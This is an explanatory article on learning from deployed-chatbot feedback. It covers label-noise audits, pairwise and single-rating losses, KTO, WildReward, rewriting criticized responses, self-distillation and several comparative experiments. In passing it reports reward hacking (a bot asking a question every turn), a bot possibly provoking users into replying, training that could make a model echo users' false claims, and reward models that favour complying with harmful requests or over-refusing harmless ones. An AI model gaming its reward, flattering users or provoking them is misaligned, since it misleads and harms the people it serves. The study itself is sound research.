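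Asking annotators the same question more than once can help separate taste from noise. If they stick to their own choices but differ from one another, taste is the likelier explanation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this test can mislead, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent while answering a different question from everyone else. They also found that removing inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so those annotators' answers had not averaged out.

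### Estimating e and b from an audit

To estimate e, a company can draw a random sample of labels from each topic and have reviewers judge the same answers without seeing the labels. If the company samples some topics more heavily than others, it should weight each topic's error rate by that topic's share of the full data.

Suppose reviewers check 400 message labels and find 120 wrong. The estimate of e is then 0.30, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.045, and the 180,000 labels in the example would be worth between roughly 17,000 and 43,000 clean ones. Even the low end is more than the clicks are worth, so a small audit can be enough to show which of the two sets is worth more.

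A small bias is much harder to measure. The company can estimate b by dividing the average of the audited labels by 1 − 2e and subtracting the reviewers' average for the same answers. With 400 message labels, however, the margin of error is about 0.22. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 8,000 audited message labels, or about 900 clicks if e is 0.1.

A randomized trial like the one with padded answers may take less work, because nobody has to review the answers. If the company shows users the same formula with or without a friendly opening, chosen at random, any gap in the average labels reveals a bias towards friendliness. With 5,000 clicks on each version and an e of 0.1, the margin of error would be about 0.05. At a click rate of 1%, collecting those 10,000 clicks would take about a million turns.

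Reviewers make mistakes too. If they err at rate a, independently of the labels, the apparent error rate e′ satisfies:

1 − 2e′ = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2a)

With e at 0.3 and a at 0.1, an audit would give an error rate of 0.34. The company can estimate a from how often two reviewers agree, using the same formula as for annotators. Reviewers' mistakes matter most when the labels are good. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of telephone speech, one listener checked 197 clips, and the estimated label accuracy was 97.1%. Three of the listener's judgments were wrong, and counting them as label errors would have made the labels look noticeably worse than they were.

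An audit of existing labels can't detect selection bias, so the company still needs ratings from a random sample of users.

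## Training on pairs, single ratings and message labels

To train a reward model on labels, a company needs a loss, which is a number that grows when the model's scores disagree with the labels. Training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the loss. Pairs, clicks and graded messages each need a different loss, and the choice affects which errors in the labels the reward model learns.

### Pairs

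Reward models trained on pairs usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses to rank chatbots. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is again the logistic function. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual loss for one pair:

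loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose an annotator picks the SUM formula over the QUERY formula, but the reward model scores QUERY at 0.8 and SUM at 0.3. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises SUM's score and lowers QUERY's by equal amounts, in proportion to the 62% probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome. If one step moved each score by the full 0.62, SUM would score 0.92 and QUERY 0.18. The probability of the annotator's choice would then be 68%, and the loss would fall to 0.39. Real steps are much smaller and change the scores indirectly, by changing the model's weights.

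### Clicks

A click concerns one response, so there is no second score to subtract. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy, which treats the score as a prediction of whether the user will press thumbs up:

P(thumbs up) = σ(r)

loss = −log σ(r) after a thumbs up, or −log(1 − σ(r)) after a thumbs down

QUERY has a score of 0.8, so the reward model predicts a thumbs up with a probability of 69%. If the user presses thumbs down, the loss is 1.17. A full step lowers the score by 0.69 to 0.11, which reduces the predicted probability to 53% and the loss to 0.75. The click doesn't directly change SUM's score.

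A classifier trained this way can rank responses by their predicted probability of a thumbs up, and Han and colleagues used their classifier's prediction as one of several rewards. Peng and colleagues' argument that such a classifier doesn't capture how responses rank and can't serve as a reward model therefore seems too strong. But using only two labels does discard detail, since an angry rejection and a mild correction both count as negative.

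### Why pairs cancel the prompt and the user's mood

Suppose a person's reaction is the sum of three things: the quality of the answer, how easy the request was to satisfy, and the person's mood. When one annotator compares two answers to the same request, the last two appear on both sides and disappear in the subtraction:

(quality of A + ease + mood) − (quality of B + ease + mood) = quality of A − quality of B

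With single ratings, no second answer's score is subtracted, so the ease of the request and the user's mood still affect the rating. A good answer (quality 1) to a hard request (ease −2) would have a 27% chance of a thumbs up, while a mediocre answer (quality 0) to an easy request (ease 1) would have a 73% chance. If the user with the hard request were also in a bad mood (−1), the good answer's chance would fall to 12%.

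This does less harm to a reward model than it might seem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions predict the same preferences, and lead to the same best language model, if their difference depends only on the prompt. So if a reward model trained on clicks learns to subtract 2 from the score of every answer to a hard request, it will still rank those answers correctly against each other. The harm comes when the model attributes the prompt's effect on ratings to the answer. For example, hard requests tend to get long answers, so the model may learn to score long answers lower. The user's mood is a bigger problem because the prompt often contains no sign of it. The model can then attribute the effect of mood only to the answer, and it needs data from many users in different moods before that effect averages out.

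The cancellation also has limits. A friendly opening or flattery that appears in only one response can still affect the comparison. Mood can affect the two sides differently, since an annotator in a hurry may prefer the shorter answer.

A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either answer is good, and the Bradley–Terry loss can't supply that information, because adding 5 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. A company that wants to withhold any answer below a certain score needs labels that reflect absolute quality.

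Comparing responses to different prompts can recover some of this information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when the responses to any one prompt were too similar. However, the prompt's difficulty no longer cancels out. The same experiments found that Bradley–Terry models did better with high-quality annotations, while reward models trained as classifiers were more robust as the error rate rose. This is somewhat encouraging for work with clicks or messages, but a model that is robust to annotation errors isn't necessarily robust to bias.

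### Training on good and bad responses without a reward model

A company can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. Methods of this kind compare the model with a frozen copy made before training. For each response, let s be:

s = log(probability of the response under the model ÷ its probability under the frozen copy)

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts this quantity in place of the reward model's score. For a pair, *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (2025) gives a loss equivalent to:

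loss = −log σ(β(s_chosen − s_rejected))

The constant β sets how strongly a change in s counts. DPO still needs pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization in *KTO* (2024) for data that only records whether a response was desirable. In a form equivalent to the one in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), the loss is:

good response: loss = λ_D(1 − σ(β(s − z₀)))

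bad response: loss = λ_U(1 − σ(β(z₀ − s)))

Here z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable responses. Suppose the model is 1.65 times as likely as the copy to write the QUERY formula, so s is 0.5, and a user presses thumbs down on the formula. If z₀ is 0.2 and the other constants are 1, the loss is 0.57. A full step lowers s by 0.24, which makes the model only 1.29 times as likely as the copy to write the formula and reduces the loss to 0.51.

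The term z₀ is meant to keep the model from bluntly raising the probability of a good response. According to *KTO*, doing so also increases the model's drift and makes no progress, so the model has to learn what made the response good.

The weights help when one kind of label dominates. If 80% of ratings are thumbs up, setting λ_U to four times λ_D gives the two kinds equal total weight. But the weighting doesn't correct selection bias.

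KTO also responds much less to surprising labels than binary cross-entropy does. If s were 5 in the example, a full step after a thumbs down would lower it by less than 0.01, whereas binary cross-entropy would lower a reward model's score of 5 by 0.99. KTO therefore limits the damage from accidental clicks on responses that the model strongly favours, but it also limits how much the model learns from genuine complaints about them.

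KTO uses single labels, so prompt difficulty doesn't cancel out, and it can do more harm here than in a reward model. If users dislike every logged answer to an impossible request, training makes all those answers less likely, including the best one. Some unrated answer must then become more likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat pair-based methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. Liu and colleagues later tried KTO on feedback in users' messages.

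### Graded messages and WildReward

Messages often show how satisfied a user was, and a loss can use the order from least to most satisfied. For WildReward, published in February 2026, Peng and colleagues sorted follow-up messages into five categories and kept four. The replies in the table are invented.

| Category | Possible reply to a formula | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's useless" | 1 |
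| Error correction | "That gives an error, I need it per month" | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "What does VLOOKUP do?" | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Clever, could it handle returns too?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "That works, thank you" | 4 |

They started from 4.8 million WildChat conversations, kept only those in English or Chinese, and dropped requests that needed images, outside documents or tools. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then assigned the categories.

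Praise was scarce, so Peng and colleagues also counted a neutral message as positive if it resembled a message with praise no more than two turns away. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They assumed that good answers come in runs, which held in 18 of the 20 examples they checked. They also used gpt-oss-120b to find users who had objected to a justified refusal, and corrected the labels in about 572 such cases. Removing the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

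The loss they used is called ordinal regression. The reward model estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of three binary cross-entropies, one for each estimate, and the final score is:

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

Suppose the model gives QUERY probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for a score of 2.7, and the user's message gets a label of 2. The correct answers to the three questions are yes, no and no, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.8, or 1.24. A full step changes the probabilities to about 0.91, 0.45 and 0.17. The score falls to 2.53 and the loss to 0.88. Most of the change comes from the second probability, where the model was most wrong. With only two categories, the loss becomes binary cross-entropy.

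Peng and colleagues chose this loss partly because it doesn't require the four labels to be equally far apart. But their final score spaces them equally, because each step up the scale adds at most one point. A company that cares more about the difference between a rejection and a correction than about the difference between interest and thanks could weight the three probabilities differently.

### How well WildReward did

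Peng and colleagues trained two reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight others. Most of the tests check whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8B | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
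| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The 8B model led on correctness in PPE and on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the factual answer despite misleading length or style. Three of the other models scored below 50 on the hard part of RM-Bench, which is worse than guessing. However, seven of the eight other models beat the 8B model on RewardBench, and four beat it on human preferences in PPE.

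Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward is robust to superficial features because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. This is plausible and would also explain why the model is better at detecting faults than at predicting which of two answers people choose. But they built WildReward on Qwen3, a newer language model than those used for most competing reward models, and did not train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison. Part of WildReward's lead may therefore come from Qwen3.

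WildReward's scores were also easier to use as a measure of confidence. After the researchers converted score differences into probabilities, its predicted accuracy differed from its actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, a reward model trained on pairs. On the roughly half of pairs with the largest score differences, WildReward chose correctly 87% of the time. A company could use such a model for the clear cases and send the rest to annotators.

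The correction of refusal labels shows that a few examples can matter a lot. RM-Bench includes both harmful requests, where refusing is the better response, and harmless ones, where answering is better.

| Version of the 4B model | Prefers refusal for harmful requests | Prefers an answer for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the search for extra praise | 68.3 | 77.5 |
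| Without the refusal correction | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without the 572 corrections, which made up 0.3% of the data, the reward model usually preferred to comply with harmful requests, but it was also much better at recognizing that harmless requests deserve an answer. The corrections moved it from favouring compliance almost everywhere to favouring refusal more often, including in some cases where refusal was wrong. The average of the two scores rose from about 63 to 81. But the search for extra praise also changed the refusal score by 22 points, although it has no obvious connection to refusals, so these scores may vary a good deal from one training run to another. A builder should test the reward model on both kinds of request and repeat the training before choosing a balance.

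Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot. The chatbot wrote several responses to each prompt, WildReward scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train the chatbot on the pair with the highest and lowest scores. When the chatbot wrote new responses throughout training, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. When it wrote all the responses before training, the average rose only to 58.6.

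### Whose judgement is in the labels?

WildReward uses gpt-oss-120b to infer labels from user messages, but its instructions allow some labels to reflect the model's own assessment of the response. The model is supposed to judge satisfaction only from the user's latest message. If that message is unclear, though, the model may check the response itself and label it as positive engagement (3) if it looks correct and helpful, or as a rejection (1) if it looks wrong or unsafe. A message like "okay, next question" can therefore produce either rating even though the user expressed no view of the response.

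The refusal check gives gpt-oss-120b the request and the response, but not the user's objection, and the model classifies the request as harmful or not. Leaving out the objection makes sense because the check is meant to overrule users who are angry at a proper refusal. But the resulting label is gpt-oss-120b's safety judgment, and the table shows how strongly these labels can affect a reward model.

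Peng and colleagues do not report how many labels came from the model's own assessment of unclear messages, so the users' contribution to the results is unknown. The model's assessments could have strongly affected the results on correctness. A model of that size can often tell which of two answers is factually right, and a smaller reward model trained on its labels may learn to do the same.

Training on more users helped, which suggests that users contributed too, although more users probably also brought more varied requests. The researchers' test of whether scores are comparable across prompts is less conclusive. WildReward separated liked from disliked responses better than models trained on pairs, which is consistent with pairs not showing how good either response is in absolute terms. But gpt-oss-120b had labelled the 948 test examples as well, before the researchers removed some complaints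 that seemed to reflect personal taste.

A company could test whether users' replies improve the labels by labelling the same responses twice, once with the replies and once without, and training a reward model on each set. If the two models did equally well, the replies would have added little. The company could also leave out every label for which the classifier had to judge the response itself.

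### Rewriting a criticized response to make a pair

A company can turn a complaint into a pair by having a language model that has seen the complaint write a better response. The new response becomes the chosen one, and the original becomes the rejected one. The company can then train with DPO or the Bradley–Terry loss, which need pairs.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft project, did this for 20,281 cases from WildChat. GPT-4 used a version of the SPUR signs to find satisfied and dissatisfied messages. It then summarized what each user wanted and wrote a new response with that summary in its instructions. For the spreadsheet exchange, the summary might be "wants a formula that works in Excel and gives monthly totals". Because some users want harmful things, the researchers also told GPT-4 to make the response safe.

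The user never sees the new response, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred it. Shi and colleagues checked 500 samples with GPT-4 as the judge. When given the user's wishes as a checklist, the judge favoured over 70% of GPT-4's rewrites. Without the checklist, it often favoured the original. In a second version of the data, the small models being trained wrote both responses, and only about half of the supposedly better ones matched the user's wishes. The researchers threw out the pairs that failed this check. The judge agreed with people in 57% of cases, compared with 63% agreement between people.

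Models trained on these pairs improved. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, the length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses without user feedback, gave 32.5%. There are exceptions in the results to Shi and colleagues' claim that their data consistently did better than UltraFeedback. With GPT-4's responses, for example, Qwen 2 reached 39.4% on their data and 40.6% on UltraFeedback. The two datasets also contain different prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the users' complaints contributed.

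Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested that more directly in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite responses using the user's follow-up and, for comparison, write new responses without seeing the old response or the feedback. They trained a copy of the model on each set of pairs.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original response | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
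|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New responses without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

The first column of results comes from real WildChat conversations, where OpenAI's o3 estimated how each user would judge the responses. Feedback improved these results by nearly 6 points. On the two standard benchmarks, feedback made almost no difference, and most of the improvement came without it. In a human study, ten participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases.

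Much of the gain also depended on an existing reward model. Jin and colleagues used one to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. With this filtering, the scores rose by about 23 points on users' conversations and 18 on the benchmarks, compared with only about 3 points on each without it. The researchers therefore still needed a reward model to decide which message feedback to use.

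Their pairs have another problem. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its responses in the logs with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user who wrote "that gives an error" was describing ChatGPT's formula, and Llama's may have worked. A company that trains on its own chatbot's logs wouldn't have this problem.

Rewriting can also teach a model to apply one user's extra condition, such as monthly totals, to everyone. Jin and colleagues partly address this by adding a summary of each user's long-term preferences to the prompt before training with DPO. The model can then learn to give statistics to the kind of user who likes them, but not to everyone. But a request for monthly totals in one table isn't a lasting preference, so the summary would probably omit it. The simplest remedy is to add the new condition to the prompt before making the pair, or to rewrite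 only the part that caused the error.

### Learning from the words themselves

Rewriting turns the content of a message into a choice between two whole responses. Some methods from 2026 use the message to find which words in the original response were at fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's follow-up and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its response had it known what was coming. They call this self-distillation, because the model with the extra information acts as a teacher for the model without it. Each token gets a score:

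token score = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model gave the token QUERY a 30% probability when given only the request, and 5% when also given the user's reply, "that gives an error, I need it per month". The token's score is log(0.05 ÷ 0.30), or about −1.8, so training makes QUERY less likely. If the name of the sales column was 90% likely in both cases, its score is zero and training doesn't push its probability up or down. A thumbs down would penalize the entire formula, including the correct parts.

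This also offers a way to ignore messages that change the subject. The scores were close to zero in examples such as a user asking for a multiplication after receiving an email draft. The researchers illustrated this with a few chosen examples, so how reliably it works in ordinary logs is less certain.

They trained on about 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback data. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five main tests. For example, its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 on difficult maths and coding questions. When the researchers used randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of ones selected for feedback, the 8B model's gains shrank, and it lost slightly on maths and coding.

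Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their self-distillation method with the untrained model and with ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the logged responses more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, probably because older models had written the responses and users had often disliked them. The researchers did not compare their method with KTO or a reward model trained on the same messages, so their results show that the messages were useful, but not that their content was more useful than their polarity.

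*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two training signals drawn from simulated users' messages. After each message, a judge model voted on whether the previous response was good, bad or neither. If the message contained a correction, the judge also condensed it into a short hint, and the model trained on how the hint would have changed its response. One version used only the votes, another used only the hints, and a third added the two losses together.

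Language models played a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the model met a user's wishes on the first attempt three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store information about the user instead of retraining the model.

| Method | One model for all three users | Separate model for each user |
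|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When users shared a model, hints alone took about twice as long as votes alone. Wang and colleagues explain that every message the judge scores can provide a vote, but only some contain a usable correction. Combining the two was fastest, but when each user had a separate model, storing notes worked about as well.

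The quality of the hints mattered too. The researchers normally chose the hint that changed the model's predictions least, because large changes can make training unstable. In a test with a larger model, combining votes with hints chosen this way took about 12 sessions. With randomly chosen hints it took 16.1, slightly worse than the 15.8 for votes alone. The simulated users' preferences were also easy to convey with a score, such as less bold text or at least 100 tokens of grading. Hints might work better when a user reports a specific error in a formula.

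In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to solve problems using either a right-or-wrong reward or a step-by-step critique of its reasoning. Training with critiques scored 16 points higher than training with the reward, and 5 points higher than showing the model a correct solution. However, a separate language model wrote the critiques, and few users would check every step of an answer, so the result is closer to what a company might get from expert annotators who write comments than from its users.

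Giving the teacher more information about later events does not always improve training. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that when the teacher saw a complete successful attempt at a task, training could leave the model worse than before, because the teacher rewarded copying that attempt even where another choice was right at that moment. The remedy was to condense the later events into feedback about each turn.

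Methods that learn from the words of a message also depend on those words being true. If a user wrongly insists that sales rose in March, the model may become more likely to agree, and self-distillation would then train it to make the same claim without the user's objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's follow-up.

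## Experiments comparing words, ratings and behaviour

A company could find out which kind of feedback works best by training one copy of its chatbot on clicks and another on messages, then asking users which copy they prefer. Several teams have run similar experiments. Most date from before 2025 and used models much weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but the reasons one signal beat another are more likely to still apply.

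### Votes and sentiment in casual chat

The experiment most favourable to users' words is in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). The researchers put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges. They asked users to vote each response up or down. Software estimated the sentiment of each user's reply by predicting which of 64 emojis would suit it.

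The researchers then trained several bots on these exchanges, each with a single reward. They rewarded one bot for getting upvotes, another for getting replies with positive sentiment, and others for getting laughter or longer replies. All of these bots started from the same model and were penalised for drifting away from it. Another bot, trained on several rewards at once and without the penalty, asked a question at every turn, often in garbled English. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what its designers wanted.

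Crowdworkers chatted with each bot and rated its quality, fluency, variety, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with about three times as many exchanges (45,179) and a different starting model. The table gives average totals with 95% confidence intervals for some of the rewards.

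| What the bot learned to seek | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Upvotes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| Laughter in the user's reply | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Longer replies from the user | 13.70 ± 1.44 | Not reported |
| Asking questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Avoiding repetition | Not reported | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
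| Nothing (the starting model) | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |

In 2019, the bot trained on sentiment scored 2.4 points more than the one trained on votes. In 2020, the bot trained on votes scored only slightly higher than the one trained on sentiment. According to a caption in the 2020 paper, other signals outperformed votes, but the vote-trained bot had a higher total than five of the seven other bots. However, six of those seven got more upvotes from new users.

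The 2019 gap is also uncertain. If the ratings are independent, it is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 2.2 points. Votes and sentiment were also just two of the eight rewards tested, and with that many to compare, a gap this large is more likely to appear by chance. Combining both years gives sentiment an advantage of about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.8, so there may be no advantage.

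In both years the starting model outscored every bot trained on feedback. In 2019, training on sentiment may have hurt the chatbot less than training on votes, but it didn't improve it. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots had learned to repeat a narrow range of replies that earned high rewards in a small dataset. That would explain why the bot rewarded for avoiding repetition did best among the trained ones.

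Jaques and colleagues think votes did poorly because there were so few, since people rarely voted even when asked to. They don't say how many votes they collected. If 5% of responses got a vote, which is close to BlenderBot's rate, the 2019 data would contain about 700 votes, compared with up to 14,000 sentiment scores. By the formula for effective sample size, 14,000 scores would be as informative as 700 error-free votes even if 39% of the scores were wrong.

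There is little sign that the votes themselves were poor. In the follow-up, the researchers used votes to choose their other rewards. They kept sentiment and laughter because upvoted responses scored higher on both, and left out conversation length because upvoted responses did not score higher on it. The small number of votes is therefore the likelier explanation for any gap, but neither experiment tests this. The researchers could have tested it by training another bot on sentiment, using only the replies to responses that also had a vote. If that bot did as badly as the vote-trained one, the small number of labels would explain the gap.

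A sentiment reward also suits casual chat. About a third of the 2019 gap came from the ratings for empathy, and bots trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive. Cheerfulness is a reasonable goal in small talk, but it wouldn't help a user fix a formula that gives an error.

### Star ratings and search behaviour at eBay

eBay had plenty of ratings, so scarcity can't explain the failure there. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings of product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Kreutzer's later work with student raters refers to this failed attempt. Shoppers had rated 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

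When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of these titles, their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave the title of a bean product one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. The annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa of 0.12), so this comparison alone doesn't prove the shoppers wrong. But Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't rule out that shoppers were rating the photo, the product or their whole purchase.

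In a more informative test, the researchers used the star ratings as rewards to train a translation model, then repeated the training with the ratings assigned at random. The model's score was the same both times, so more ratings of this kind would not have helped.

eBay also recorded what shoppers did when they searched. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English and found matching products, and the shopper saw the product titles in Spanish. When the shopper clicked a title, eBay stored it with the query. The researchers kept 164,065 of these records, about 15% of the total, after removing cases where the search or the query translation had probably gone wrong. They then rewarded the model for translating titles with the words that shoppers had typed. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the title used "cerradura", another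 word for a lock. The reward favours "candado".

| Training | BLEU | Match with shoppers' queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 | Not reported |
| Random ratings as rewards | 28.19 | Not reported |
| Imitating all rated translations, whatever their stars | 34.47 | 62.92 |
| Imitating only five-star translations | 34.35 | Not reported |
| Imitating all translations from the search log | 34.39 | 63.21 |
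| Search log, with a reward for matching the query | 34.52 | 68.12 |

BLEU rose by 6 points in the experiment with search behaviour and did not rise in the one with star ratings. Nearly all of the gain came from imitating eBay's existing translations, as the model had never seen product titles before. The reward for matching queries added only 0.13 points. It had a larger effect on the match with shoppers' own words, which rose from 63.2 to 68.1. Some improvement was to be expected because the model had trained on this measure, although the test used new queries.

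The queries probably helped because shoppers wrote them to find something, before seeing any translated title, so a bad photo or a late parcel couldn't affect the wording. A query also showed which words a shopper would use, whereas a star rating gave the whole title one score. The researchers used the click mainly to confirm that the title was relevant, so they didn't need to interpret it as praise.

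The experiment can't separate these advantages because the stars and the queries belonged to different sets of titles, and the researchers used them in different training methods. In a fairer test, shoppers would have rated the titles in the search log. Still, the results suggest looking for behaviour that reveals what the user needed. In the spreadsheet exchange, this might be the formula the user finally keeps, since it shows the right answer without the user having to rate the wrong one.

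### Ratings, comments and corrections on the same responses

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, collected several kinds of feedback on the same responses. They paid crowdworkers to chat with bots about tasks such as finding healthy recipes or a child-friendly resort in the Bahamas. The crowdworkers marked each response as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they wrote what was wrong and identified the source of the problem. Depending on the source, they then supplied a better search query, picked the search result the bot should have used, or wrote a better response.

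The first round produced 38,523 responses for training, and crowdworkers found no problem with 52% of them. The researchers used this feedback to train two bots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about 3 billion parameters. They then measured the share of each bot's responses that were good in new conversations with crowdworkers.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
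| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not, used to choose among candidate responses | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Satisfactory or not, used to steer each word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better responses | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the search and the use of results | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Those corrections plus satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to a particular step were the most useful single kind of feedback, and adding the simple ratings improved both bots further. The two therefore seem to have contributed different information, so a company has reason to collect both.

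Written comments did about as well as ratings for BlenderBot 2 and worse for SeeKeR. These results probably understate what comments can do, because Xu and colleagues used them crudely. They trained the bot to produce the comment itself, marked as different from an ordinary reply, in the hope that its responses would also improve. But a bot that learns to write "you ignored my price range" may still ignore price ranges. Newer methods use comments more directly, by rewriting the response or finding the faulty words.

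The choice of measure also matters. The share of good responses closely resembles the ratings used in training, which may have given ratings an advantage. Crowdworkers also rated each bot out of five at the end of a conversation, and there the order was reversed:

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 3.52 |
| Written comments | 3.22 | 3.55 |
| Satisfactory or not, used to steer each word | 3.07 | 3.48 |

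These differences are small, but bots trained on ratings alone were no better than untrained ones by this measure.

Because people were paid to label every response, rare clicks and silent users were not a problem. But the experiment therefore compares kinds of information, not the messages and clicks that a public chatbot would receive. Xu and colleagues expect that asking ordinary users for such detailed feedback could discourage them.

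Feedback given to one model may also be useful for training a later one. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on corrections given to the much smaller bots and gave good responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size that had seen only a few examples. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations, though, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the old corrections.

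### Long replies and joyful replies

Companies can also use data on ordinary users' behaviour without asking them for anything. Pang and colleagues tried this with 3.1 million BlenderBot responses from its public deployment. They compared different criteria for labelling a response as good, such as whether the user replied, whether the reply was long enough, and whether it was both long enough and expressed a certain feeling. For each criterion, a scoring model then chose among candidate responses.

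Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with BlenderBot's usual ones. In the table, the win margin is the percentage of comparisons the chosen responses won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 checked 200 responses of each kind for controversial or unfriendly content. Its judgments on such questions matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| What counted as a good response | Win margin | Controversial | Unfriendly |
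|---|---|---|---|
| Usual BlenderBot responses | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words and positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding long user replies gave the largest win margin, but BlenderBot's unfriendly responses rose from 18 to 25 out of 200. Rewarding joyful replies did nearly as well and cut controversial responses from 34 to 17 out of 200, a fall that is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in unfriendly responses could easily be chance, but a real effect is plausible because rewarding any reply at all produced the same rise, along with the most controversial responses. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have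 been provoking people into answering.

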